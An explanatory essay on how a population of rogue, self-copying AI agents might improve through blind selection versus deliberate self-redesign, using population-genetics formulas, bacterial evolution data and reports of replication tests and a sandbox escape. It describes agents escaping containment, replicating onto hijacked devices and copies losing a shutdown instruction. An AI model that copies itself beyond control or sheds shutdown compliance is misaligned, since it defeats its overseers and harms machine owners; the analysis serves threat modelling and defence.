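# Blind selection and deliberate redesign: how fast each could improve a population of rogue AI agents

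## What is blind selection, what is deliberate redesign, and why compare them?

A rogue AI population is a group of AI agents that run on computers and copy themselves to new ones without human control. Nobody has yet reported one. Researchers study the possibility because AI models can already carry out many of the steps required, and because a population that spreads might also get better at spreading.

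A population of rogue AI agents could improve in two ways. In blind selection, copies differ by accident, and those that happen to spread well come to outnumber the rest, as drug-resistant bacteria do in a hospital. In deliberate redesign, an agent studies its own code and notes, works out a change, tests it and keeps it if it helps, as an engineer does with a product. Both could happen at once in the same population, so the question is which would account for most of the improvement.

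### The parts of an agent and what a copy inherits

An AI agent is built around a model, which is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, of which even a small language model has billions, and they normally stay the same while the model runs. A language model on its own only turns one piece of text into another. To act, it needs a scaffold, an ordinary program that repeatedly feeds the model text, reads its output, runs any commands in that output and feeds back the results. The scaffold supplies tools, such as a web browser, and a prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. In an early replication experiment, researchers at Fudan University in China gave two language models a scaffold of this sort. The models could not have copied themselves without the tools, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*.

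An agent that works for hours also writes notes for itself in files, about what it has tried, what failed and what remains to do. Since the model's weights do not change as the agent works, nearly everything the agent learns on the job is either in these files or in the text the model is currently reading.

A copy inherits what its parent sends. It needs weights and a scaffold to run by itself. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which the models that succeeded copied both (the article calls the scaffold a "harness"). The copied weights are normally identical to the parent's. The parent can also send all, some or none of its notes. Anything the model was reading when the copying began is lost to the copy and its descendants unless the parent saves it first. Animals pass on their genes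 but mostly not their experience. An agent can pass on its experience too, because it can send its copy any file it has written, even one from the same day.

Copies of an AI agent are hard to count because one copy can run across several machines. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which researchers spread a single model over fifteen cheap television boxes, as RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ навчився самостійно поширюватися* describes. Those fifteen boxes together make one individual. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms at Georgia Tech, objected to the word "self-replicating" partly for this reason. For questions about evolution, the number that matters is the number of complete working agents, however many machines each one occupies.

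### Why a thousand identical copies cannot evolve

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals must differ from one another (variation). Some kinds must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in reproduction). Offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause those different rates (inheritance). None of these conditions requires genes or life. Hendrycks (2023) concluded in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet all three.

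A rogue population might not meet the first condition, variation, at least at the start. Suppose one agent has made a thousand exact copies of itself. Inheritance is perfect, and some copies leave more copies than others, because one lands on a fast machine that nobody watches and another on a laptop whose owner wipes the disk the next day. But all the copies and their descendants are the same agent, so the population can grow from a thousand to a million without its members getting better at anything.

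The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris gives the arithmetic behind this. Call the average number of working copies that a variant leaves per generation its fitness. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher: if copying introduces no new variants, then

gain in mean fitness per generation = variance of fitness ÷ mean fitness.

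Suppose half the population belongs to a variant that leaves 1.0 copies and half to one that leaves 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the mean rises by about 0.009 in the next generation. The variance includes only differences between variants, not differences due to luck, so for a thousand identical agents both the variance and the gain are zero. As the better variant takes over, the variance shrinks, and so does the gain. Once every agent belongs to the best of the original variants, improvement stops until something supplies a new one.

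Philosophers have criticized Lewontin's conditions, and one criticism matters for software. Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that a population can change even when two variants leave the same average number of offspring, if one reproduces faster. If two agents each leave two copies per generation, but one takes two days and the other takes four, then after four days the faster agent has four grandchildren and the slower one has two children. Their fitness per generation is the same, so any estimate of how fast a rogue population evolves also has to include the generation time, meaning the average time from an agent's start to the start of its copies.

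### Three responses to an unfamiliar device

Suppose a rogue population has spread through office computers, and its copies start reaching a type of TV box with a different chip. The setup program, the part of the scaffold that gets a new copy running, nearly always crashes on these boxes.

People had to adapt older malicious software to different hardware too. The Mirai botnet of 2016, a network of hijacked devices, ran on routers and cameras with several kinds of chip, but Bailey told Engadget that each new kind took human work, at least recompiling the program. An AI agent doing that work would be new. In Anthropic's tests, a small model set up a working server for itself on eight of nine types of hardware, according to ynet's *כמו וירוס*.

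Under blind selection, no agent works on the problem. An error in one agent's settings file happens to make its setup program wait ten minutes before giving up, rather than the usual one, and its copies inherit the error. The longer wait makes no difference on office computers, but on the slow television boxes it produces a working copy where setup would otherwise crash. Agents with the faulty file therefore leave more copies on television boxes, and after enough generations most of the agents there have it. The selection is called blind because errors arise regardless of whether they help. Most such errors would do nothing or do harm, and the population loses copies to each harmful one.

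Inherited learning works differently because a parent passes on what it has learned. Suppose a parent fails six times to start a copy on a machine, then finds on the seventh try that an older version of some piece of software runs. It sends the copy with a note about this, so the copy can start with the working version on the next machine. Biologists call such a process Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. He was wrong about giraffes, but agents can pass on what they learn through notes. RBC-Ukraine reports that in Anthropic's tests, parent models gave their children notes about errors and fixes, after which the rate of successful set-ups nearly doubled.

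In deliberate redesign, the agent changes its own setup program. It reads the record of the crash, writes four new versions of the program, and tests each one on a computer it already controls. One version works nine times out of ten, so the agent puts it into every copy it makes from then on. It may also send the new version to agents that are already running, so the improvement need not wait for the next generation. Testing the three bad versions takes a few hours of computing, but no descendants are lost to them. "Deliberate" here means that the agent made the change to serve an aim and checked it against that aim before adopting it. The word doesn't imply that the agent is conscious.

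The categories overlap. An agent might test a fix and then record it as a note, which could fit under either heading. Redesign also involves some selection, since the agent makes several variants and keeps the best. The important difference is that in redesign a variant survives if it does well on the agent's evaluator, the test the agent uses to judge whether a change is better, while in blind selection the only test is how many copies the variant leaves in the world.

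*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three processes of this kind in one mathematical model, which it calls Darwinian, Lamarckian and "agent-directed" evolution. In Darwinian evolution, agents inherit fixed behaviour and the population adapts only through selection. Lamarckian evolution adds learning that passes to offspring. In agent-directed evolution, agents also generate variants of themselves, keep the best, and decide how many to try. Selection continues while agents learn and search.

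### Where the question comes from

The idea that design would beat selection is older than these AI systems. In their essay *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design a new class of organisms that would then reproduce and evolve on their own. They expected this evolution to be extremely rapid. Their evidence was human culture, which went from language to landing people on the Moon in perhaps fifty thousand years. They thought culture moved this fast because people pass on what they have learned directly and invent things by conscious design, whereas biological evolution relies on random changes. They thought artificial organisms could change their own bodies in the same two ways. To illustrate this, they retold Lamarck's story with a giraffe that realises longer necks would suit its young and genetically engineers them accordingly.

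This is an argument by analogy, and it includes no measured rate for anything artificial. Farmer and Belin acknowledged that random changes to a computer virus almost always destroyed it, so the viruses of their day evolved mainly because human programmers rewrote them. The analogy also doesn't show how much of culture's speed came from conditions that a hidden population of agents might lack, such as long periods of peace and many people checking one another's work.

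Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He also argued that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, since many generations of AI could pass within minutes. He focused less on rogue copies than on competition among companies and armed forces, which adopt and copy whatever AI performs best.

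The two claims overlap. Hendrycks counts it as inheritance when agents "design similar but better agents", so what he calls natural selection includes much of what Farmer and Belin called design. Comparing the speeds of selection and design requires a narrower term, so "blind selection" here means selection among variants that arose by accident, excluding those an agent made on purpose.

### What depends on the answer

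If blind selection causes most of the change, the population shifts toward whatever traits spread, even if no person or agent intends it. Suppose the first agent's prompt included an instruction to shut down when the owner of a machine asks. A damaged file then leaves one copy without that line. Owners remove the agents that comply, the copy without the line stays, and in time its descendants make up the whole population. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions, which kill the cubs of rivals and so leave more young of their own, without aiming to spread their genes.

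If most of the change comes from redesign, the agents' own aims and tests set its direction. The instruction to shut down could survive a hundred redesigns if the agents want to keep it and their tests check for it, and so could a harmful aim. The tests can also be wrong. An agent that judges its setup programs by whether installation finishes, and never checks whether the copy is still running a day later, will get quickly and steadily better at producing copies that stop running overnight. Lo and Zhao prove a general form of this in their model, where trying more variants with a mistaken evaluator only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection acts on real outcomes, so it can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

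The comparison also matters to defenders. The pace of blind selection depends on how many copies there are, how fast they replicate and how much they differ, so cleaning infected machines slows the improvement as well as the spread. But a single agent with spare computing time could keep redesigning itself without making any copies.

### Rogue populations as of December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public report of AI agents sustaining and spreading themselves outside human control, though there had been lesser incidents. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue activity into four types and finds that two have happened: agents have broken into other people's systems and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. In October, Sourbut still called the other two types hypothetical. These are infiltration by AI insiders and full escape, which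 a rogue population would require.

In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Whether "rogue" is the right word for this is in dispute. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents did what their training had taught them to do, in sandboxes with very lax security. Whether or not the agents were rogue, the incident did not leave behind a population running and reproducing on hijacked machines.

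Models have come closer to self-replication in laboratory tests. Anthropic found in October that models with under 30 billion weights could perform the separate steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence, while some stronger models completed it in simplified tests with certain security steps removed, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The company projected that small models would replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Chris Canal, whose firm EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry in earnest around the summer of 2027, but acknowledged that Anthropic may know more than he does. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois found the research unsurprising. In The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across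 smart gadgets* (2026), he says the larger present danger is human criminals who use AI to improve their attacks.

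## How fast can selection alone improve a population?

The average fitness of a population can change between generations only if the fitter agents leave a larger share of the copies or the copies differ from their parents. In the early 1970s, the population geneticist George Price combined both effects in one equation. It applies to anything that makes copies of itself, whatever causes the differences, so it can express blind selection and deliberate redesign in the same units.

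### The Price equation

Let z be the value of a trait that varies from agent to agent, such as the number of minutes the setup program waits before giving up, and let w be the number of working copies an agent leaves. The copies may differ from their parent, so let Δz be the copies' average value of z minus the parent's. A bar over a letter means the average over the whole population.

A parent with three copies counts three times in the next generation. To get the new average of the trait, take the average of w × (z + Δz) and divide it by w̄, because the total number of agents has changed too. Subtract the old average z̄, multiply through by w̄, and the result is the Price equation:

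w̄ × (change in z̄) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here E means "the average of". The first term is the effect of selection. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus w̄ × z̄, and it is positive when agents with a high z tend to leave more copies. The second term is the effect of transmission, meaning any difference between parents and copies, weighted towards parents that leave more copies. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the example of very sick individuals, who would pass on a badly distorted trait if they had young. They have none, so the distortion doesn't affect the population.

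Fitness is itself a trait, so w can take the place of z. The covariance of w with itself is its variance, and dividing by w̄ gives

change in w̄ = Var(w) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δw) ÷ w̄

If every copy is exactly as fit as its parent, the second term is zero and Fisher's theorem is what remains.

In the earlier example, where half the agents leave 1.0 copies and half leave 1.2, selection raises the average of 1.1 by 0.009. If each parent also redesigns its copies so that each leaves 0.05 more copies than the parent did, the transmission term is 0.05, over five times the selection term, and the average rises to 1.159.

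The 0.05 is only an illustration, and agents might not find such a change every generation. But selection's contribution will certainly shrink. After 20 generations without redesign, the better variant makes up 97% of the population and selection adds less than 0.001 per generation.

Transmission can also lower fitness. Suppose that copying damages one agent in a hundred so badly that it leaves no copies. This lowers mean fitness by 0.011 in the first generation, which is more than selection raises it. In later generations selection removes damaged agents about as fast as copying produces them, so part of selection's effect goes into maintaining fitness rather than raising it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay. For the same reason, Harris warns that mean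 fitness is sure to rise only when mutation, the appearance of new inherited differences, is very rare.

### The life of one favourable variant

Fisher's theorem describes averages, but a new variant starts as a single agent and can be lost by chance. Suppose a variant has a selection coefficient, s, of 0.1. In a population of constant size, the average agent leaves one copy, so an agent with this variant leaves 1.1 on average. If the number of copies varies randomly around that average, following a Poisson distribution, the probability that the first agent leaves none is e^−1.1, or 33%. For a variant with a very small advantage, the probability is about 37%, as *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* notes.

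The variant can still die out later. Call the chance that its line survives for good p. The line dies out only if the line of every copy does, which leads to the equation

1 − p = e^−(1+s)p

For small s, the solution is close to p = 2s, as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane found in the 1920s. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports simulations with a population of 250,000 that match Haldane's figure for small s and give lower values as s grows. At s = 0.1, the equation gives 18% instead of Haldane's 20%, so more than four out of five variants with a 10% advantage disappear by chance. Of variants with a 1% advantage, 98% disappear.

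The 2 in Haldane's formula depends on how much the number of offspring varies by chance. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher, 2007) puts a beneficial variant's chance of surviving at about s in a model where that number varies more widely, and at about 2.8s for cells that divide in two. The chance for rogue agents would probably be at the low end, since one that lands on a fast, unwatched server might leave dozens of copies while most leave none. New variants are more likely to survive in a growing population, because even an average agent then leaves more than one copy.

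A variant that survives its first generations grows steadily. Its numbers relative to everyone else rise by about a tenth per generation when s = 0.1, so the time it takes to go from one agent to half of a population of N is about

ln(N) ÷ s generations

where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to 92 generations for N = 10,000 and 138 for N = 1,000,000. A population a hundred times larger needs only half as long again, because growth is exponential. In the smaller population the variant spends the first 46 generations getting to 1%, so for half of the sweep a random sample of agents would probably miss it. Displacing the last of the old variant takes about as long as the climb to half.

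Desai and Fisher correct this formula slightly. Variants that escape early extinction have usually been lucky, which gives them a head start, so the time is closer to ln(Ns) ÷ s. The two sweeps then take about 69 and 115 generations. If the advantage were 1% instead of 10%, each would take several times longer.

### When favourable variants compete

Each sweep adds one improvement, so the long-run speed of evolution also depends on how often new favourable variants arise. The next section covers this rate for AI agents. Suppose the chance U that a new agent carries a new favourable mutation is 1 in 100,000.

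In a population of 1,000 agents, such a mutation turns up once in 100 generations. In Desai and Fisher's model about a tenth of them survive when s = 0.1, so the population waits 1,000 generations for each success, which then sweeps in about 46. Nearly all the time goes on waiting. Twice as many agents would halve the wait, and the speed of evolution, v, is simply

v = N × U × s²

One factor of s is the chance of survival and the other is the gain from each sweep.

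In a large population, the next favourable mutation appears before the last one has finished spreading, and the two then compete, which biologists call clonal interference. Suppose one agent inherits the longer wait that helps on television boxes, and another inherits a shorter list of files to send, which makes copying quicker. Both lines grow, but each agent copies only itself, so no agent gets both changes unless one of them arises again in the other line. When the two lines meet, one can take over only by displacing the other, and the displaced line's improvement disappears with it.

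Desai and Fisher worked out what happens when many such lines compete at once. Most favourable mutations strike agents of average fitness, whose descendants will lose to those of the leaders anyway. The ones that matter strike the few agents that are already ahead. More agents help only indirectly: the average takes longer to catch up with the leaders, who therefore get further ahead and have more time to pick up another mutation. In a population that has settled into a steady pace, the average and the leaders advance at the same speed. Setting the two speeds equal gives

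v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] ÷ [ln(s/U)]²

With s = 0.1 and U = 1 in 100,000, as before, s/U is 10,000 and its natural logarithm is 9.21. With 100,000 agents, Ns is also 10,000, so v is 0.01 × 9.21 ÷ 84.8, or about 0.0011 per generation. With 10 million agents, ln(Ns) rises to 13.8 and v to 0.0022, so a population 100 times as large evolves only twice as fast.

| Number of agents | Gain in fitness per generation | Generations per favourable change |
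|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0011 | 92 |
| 10 million | 0.0022 | 46 |
| 1 billion | 0.0033 | 31 |

The first row uses the simple formula for small populations. The row for 100,000 is at the boundary between the two regimes. Desai and Fisher's separate formula for mid-sized populations gives nearly the same speed for that row, about 0.0010.

When a population has filled all the machines it can reach, the average agent leaves one copy, however good the agents have become. "Fitness" in the table therefore measures how much faster today's agents would multiply than the original agent if the two ran side by side. At a gain of 0.0022 per generation, this relative fitness doubles after roughly 320 generations.

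The mutation rate, U, matters more than population size. In the population of 10 million, raising U tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, doubles the speed again. Getting the same increase from population size alone would take about 100 billion agents.

Desai and Fisher's simplest model assumes that all favourable mutations are equally good, that their effects add up, that the supply of them never runs out, and that there are no harmful mutations. When favourable mutations differ in benefit, large improvements tend to outcompete small ones. The assumption of endless supply probably overstates what selection can achieve more than the others do. A setup program has only so many settings that a lucky error could improve, and this kind of progress ends once they are right.

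Interference is weaker when individuals can combine their changes. Biologists call this recombination, and it happens in sexual reproduction and when bacteria take up one another's DNA. In *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, Cooper (2007) tested the effect in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, using a small ring of DNA that lets cells exchange genes. Recombination sped up adaptation about three times as much in populations with a high mutation rate, where favourable mutations had to compete, as in populations with a low one. One mutation found in six of the high-rate populations also spread more slowly where cells couldn't exchange genes. In *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, Cohen simulated bacteria that pick up DNA and found that recombination helped most at intermediate population sizes.

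Agents that swapped parts of their files could get the same benefit without understanding either part. If the agent with the longer wait received the other's shorter list, its copies would have both improvements, and neither line would have to lose out to the other. But a random swap could break a working program, since files from two agents may be incompatible. Still, a rogue population that exchanges files could evolve considerably faster than the table indicates.

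### When chance or copying errors overwhelm selection

Selection is less effective in small populations. In a population of N agents, a new variant that neither helps nor hurts has a 1 in N chance of eventually becoming the ancestor of the whole population. A variant with an advantage s has a hardly better chance if Ns is near 1 or below, because random changes in numbers (genetic drift) outweigh the advantage.

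By the standard formula of population genetics, a helpful variant with s = 0.001 has a 0.32% chance of taking over a population of 500 agents (Ns = 0.5). A neutral variant has a 0.20% chance, and a harmful one with s = −0.001 has a 0.12% chance. Since harmful errors are far more common than helpful ones, a population this small could easily get worse over time. In a population of 50,000, the same helpful variant is a hundred times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and the harmful one has practically no chance.

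Drift therefore sets a minimum size for the improvements selection can act on. A group of 500 agents can evolve through large improvements, such as a setup program that works where it used to crash, but not through ones that cut the failure rate by only a thousandth. One large population also keeps slight improvements better than many small, isolated populations with the same total number of agents.

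Mutation creates a second limit. Without it selection runs out of variants, but with too much of it the copies no longer resemble their parents closely enough. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen found that there is a maximum amount of information a genome can hold at a given mutation rate. Suppose the best variant leaves k times as many copies as its rivals, and its inherited instructions have L characters, each of which has a chance u of being wrong in a copy. A fraction of about e^−uL of its copies are perfect. The variant keeps its place only if k × e^−uL is greater than 1, which means

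L < ln(k) ÷ u

With an advantage of 10%, k is 1.1 and its natural logarithm is 0.095. Instructions of 10,000 characters then survive only if copying gets fewer than about 1 character in 105,000 wrong. Above this error threshold, the best sequence disappears and the population drifts among inferior ones, as *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* explains.

The exact threshold depends on what errors do. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, most of the literature on it assumes one good sequence, many equally poor ones, and no fatal mutations. Software is different, since an agent whose program crashes on startup leaves no copies and so can't crowd out the good ones. Population size has little effect on the threshold, which exists even in an infinite population. Ordinary file copying makes so few errors that a rogue population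 would be far below the threshold, but agents that rewrote their notes from memory each time they were copied could be near it.

Errors also change which variant wins. Suppose variant A makes 1.3 copies on average but is so delicate that 30% of them fail, while variant B makes 1.1 and 5% fail. A leaves 0.91 working copies and B leaves 1.05, so B takes over. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because B sits on a low, broad plateau of fitness and A on a high, narrow peak. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect. In a rogue population, it would favour simple scaffolds that tolerate faults over clever ones that often break.

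### How much information can selection add?

The formulas so far depend on s and U, which nobody has measured for AI agents. Some biologists have looked for a more general limit by asking how much information selection can add to a population per generation. They measure this information in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured information by improbability. If a variant starts as a fraction p of the population and takes over, the gain is log₂(1/p) bits. A variant that starts as one agent in a million yields 20 bits. At s = 0.1, it takes over in 138 generations, a gain of 0.14 bits per generation. Haldane had shown that the total number of deaths (or failures to reproduce) needed to establish a variant doesn't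 depend on how strongly selection favours it. Kimura pointed out that this total equals the information gained, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts. Kimura estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in 500 million years.

A file setting with two possible values holds one bit, yet by Kimura's method, spreading one value through the whole population can yield 20. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that selection between only two possible types can never create more than one bit. Kimura's figure reflects how rare the variant was at the start more than how much design the population has gained.

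*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a limit that Worden first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has n offspring, a species gains at most about log₂(n/2) bits of useful design per generation over the long run. The reasoning is simplest for agents that copy themselves without a partner. If each makes four copies and one survives, selection has picked one of four possibilities, or two bits. In practice the gain is smaller because many deaths are due to luck.

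At one bit per generation, 1,000 generations of selection would determine 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, which is about two lines of a program. Two lines can matter a great deal if they contain the right waiting time. But at that rate, selection alone could not write a long new program in a few thousand generations.

The physicist David MacKay disputed the limit in 1999. In his model, a population doubles each generation and then the less fit half dies. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, in line with Kimura and Worden. If parents also recombine their genes, it gains about √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. This is because shuffling two parents' genes produces children whose numbers of good bits vary by about √G, so removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount. Worden takes the human genome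 to be 100 million bits, which would give a gain of about 10,000 bits per generation.

MacKay assumed that fitness is the sum of many small, independent contributions. Worden calls this absurd for living things. A chain of chemical reactions stops if any enzyme in it fails, so fitness resembles a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. Worden concedes that his proof isn't rigorous, and that a species can briefly exceed the limit by recovering an ability whose genes it still carries.

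Software has both kinds of trait. Changes to waiting times, file sizes and the number of retries can each improve an agent a little, much as MacKay assumed. A setup program, however, produces no copies unless every step works. Recombination would probably help agents adjust settings much more than it would help them acquire new programs.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound that covers populations with and without recombination. For agents that copy themselves singly, the information gained in a generation is at most the population size, N, times a measure of how much fitness varies. Selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on many parts at once. It can then gain up to N bits per unit of variation, compared with only one bit when it acts most strongly. Hledík and colleagues attribute Kimura's and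 Worden's stricter limits to models that left out chance.

This bound is far higher than what selection usually achieves. For 10,000 agents split evenly between fitness 1.0 and 1.2, it is about 60 bits per generation, even though there are only two variants. The bound shows that selection isn't always limited to one bit per generation, but not that any population gains much more than that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the one-bit limit into the debate about AI with his blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where he used it to argue that evolution is a weak designer compared with human intelligence. He calculated that selection could maintain no more than 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA, but the results of a simulation he wrote to check this didn't match. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote the simulation and found that as the mutation rate falls, the amount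 selection can maintain rises much faster than Yudkowsky had calculated. Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation but kept the broader view, arguing that nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. Measured rates are therefore a better basis than a universal limit for arguing that selection is slow.

### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The best measurements come from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, all from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh sugar solution, where it grows a hundredfold until the sugar runs out. That takes about 6.6 doublings, so each day adds that many generations. They also freeze samples so that they can later revive the ancestors and have them compete against their descendants.

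Researchers measure microbial fitness by growing an evolved strain and its ancestor in one flask and comparing how much each grows. Under the definition in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026), a fitness of 1.7 means that the evolved strain doubles 1.7 times while the ancestor doubles once. This measure fails if the ancestor isn't growing, so if defenders were shrinking a rogue population, researchers would need to compare its variants over a fixed time instead.

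Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, followed nine of the populations to 60,000 generations, which takes about 25 years. The curve that best described the earlier data was

fitness = (0.00515 × generations + 1)^0.095

By this curve, fitness rises 26% in the first 2,000 generations, or ten months. It reaches 1.66 times the ancestor's level at 40,000 generations and 1.72 times at 60,000. The researchers tested the prediction with more than 1,100 new competitions. The bacteria gained 5.1% between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, which took eight years. The curve had predicted a gain of 3.9%, and a rival curve with a ceiling had predicted 1.3%.

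*What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that the bacteria's early progress came in steps, as individual mutations with large effects spread through the population. Progress then slowed because favourable mutations compete with one another, as in Desai and Fisher's model, and because each one is worth less to a bacterium that is already well adapted. The table above omits this second effect and counts every favourable change as worth 10%, however well adapted the agent already is. In the table's units, the bacteria gained about 0.00009 per generation over the first 2,000 generations, less than a tenth of the speed for 100,000 agents. From 40,000 to 60,000 generations, they improved hundreds of times more slowly than the agents in the table.

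The experiment also supports the idea that higher mutation rates speed up improvement. Several populations evolved a much higher mutation rate early on, and their fitness rose faster, as a model of competing mutations had predicted. A rogue population's fitness might not follow the same smooth curve, because the bacteria live in a constant environment, while defenders would keep changing the agents' environment.

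Selection did produce one new ability. One population evolved to feed on citrate, a chemical in the sugar solution that the ancestor could not use as food. None of the other eleven had done so by the time of the 2015 study.

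## Where would random inherited differences between AI copies come from?

The speeds in the last section's table assume that one new agent in 100,000 carries a favourable mutation. Nobody has measured this rate for AI agents. It could be far lower, because computers copy files exactly.

### Exact copying as a brake on evolution

In 2007 Yudkowsky used the Price equation to argue that machines can copy themselves without evolving. His essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* considers microscopic machines that carry encrypted building instructions. Flipping a single bit scrambles all the instructions, so a machine with altered instructions can't build anything. The working machines are all alike, so selection has almost nothing to act on. Yudkowsky allowed that a machine might still pass on an assembly error that isn't in its instructions. In his example, such an error cuts the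 copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds. An advantage that small would need more than a billion generations to spread through a million machines.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) set a design goal they called nonevolvability. They wanted small changes to a replicator's design to produce copies that don't work at all.

Ordinary software has a milder safeguard called a checksum, a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. The receiver computes it again and asks for a new copy if the two numbers differ. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, cite an error rate for animal and plant cells of at most one per 10 billion DNA letters. At one error per 10 billion bits, a model with 9 billion 16-bit weights, or 144 billion bits, would pick up about 14 errors in each copy. But a 32-bit checksum misses only about one damaged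 file in 4.3 billion, and longer checksums miss practically none. Even if a tenth of all transfers went wrong in a population of 10 million agents, it would take about 4,300 generations for one damaged copy to get past a 32-bit checksum, and the damage would probably not be an improvement.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a single step of evolution can do harm. If a circuit stops the machines from copying without limit, one machine whose descendants lack a working circuit could start an exponential spread. Accidents are far more likely to break a mechanism than to build one, so exact copying protects least against faults that only have to remove a restraint.

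### Faults and rounding in the weights

A checksum shows whether the copy matches the parent's file, but the parent's file may be damaged. If a bit flips on the parent's disk and the parent then computes a new checksum, the damaged file matches it and all later copies inherit the fault. A flip in working memory usually disappears when the program restarts. *ReaLM* (2025) leaves memory faults out of its experiments because error-correcting memory deals with them effectively. Servers usually have such memory, but cheap television boxes usually don't.

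These faults are blind, and those on disk are heritable, but they seldom help. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the top bit of its exponent, which sets the number's scale, changes it by a factor of 2^128. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three language models and found that a few exponent bits account for most of the damage in another 16-bit format. In *RangeGuard* (2026), a low rate of random flips reduced a language model to near-guesswork in 10 of 100 trials. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small model with about 3 in every 10,000 bits flipped. The model failed badly in 26 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others.

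Compression is a more likely source of change in a rogue population. To fit a model onto a small device, an agent can round each weight from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks a 9-billion-weight model from 18 gigabytes to 4.5. The copy can't recover the lost precision by itself, so its descendants inherit the rounded weights. The agent chooses to compress the model, but the small changes in behaviour that rounding causes are accidental. They also lack variety, since agents that round the same model with the same program get the same result. The main benefit is probably that the smaller model can run on more machines.

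### Why random changes to billions of weights rarely help

A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training computes the gradient, the direction in which a small step improves the model fastest. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random step's length lies along the gradient, which is one part in 84,000 for a model with 7 billion weights. Half the time, that part points the wrong way. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from this geometry that direct random search is ineffective and unstable for large language models.

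According to *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026), replacing the gradient with a measurement along one random direction multiplies the number of steps by about d, the number of weights, for smooth, bowl-shaped problems. Measuring m directions per step divides the number of steps by m, but the total number of measurements stays about the same. A job that takes 1,000 steps with gradients would need on the order of 7 trillion measurements for a model with 7 billion weights.

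A gradient contains a number for each of the d weights, while a score is a single number. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, found that using only scores slows convergence by a factor of √d. The error falls only with the square root of the number of trials, so making up that factor takes d times as many trials. Cleverer methods can't avoid this slowdown in general. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, proved that for the hardest problems of a broad class, any method that uses only scores needs roughly d times as many queries as one that uses gradients.

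Some problems are easier. In *Gradientless Descent*, Golovin, Karro and colleagues (2019) showed that if the score depends on only k directions, the number of trials can grow with k and only slightly with the total number of weights. Language models may have this property, though it is difficult to verify, according to *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026).

Experiments suggest that how often a random change to a model's weights helps depends on the starting model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made a thousand random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. In larger models, a larger share of the changes improved the score on a given task. In small or untrained models, improvements were very rare.

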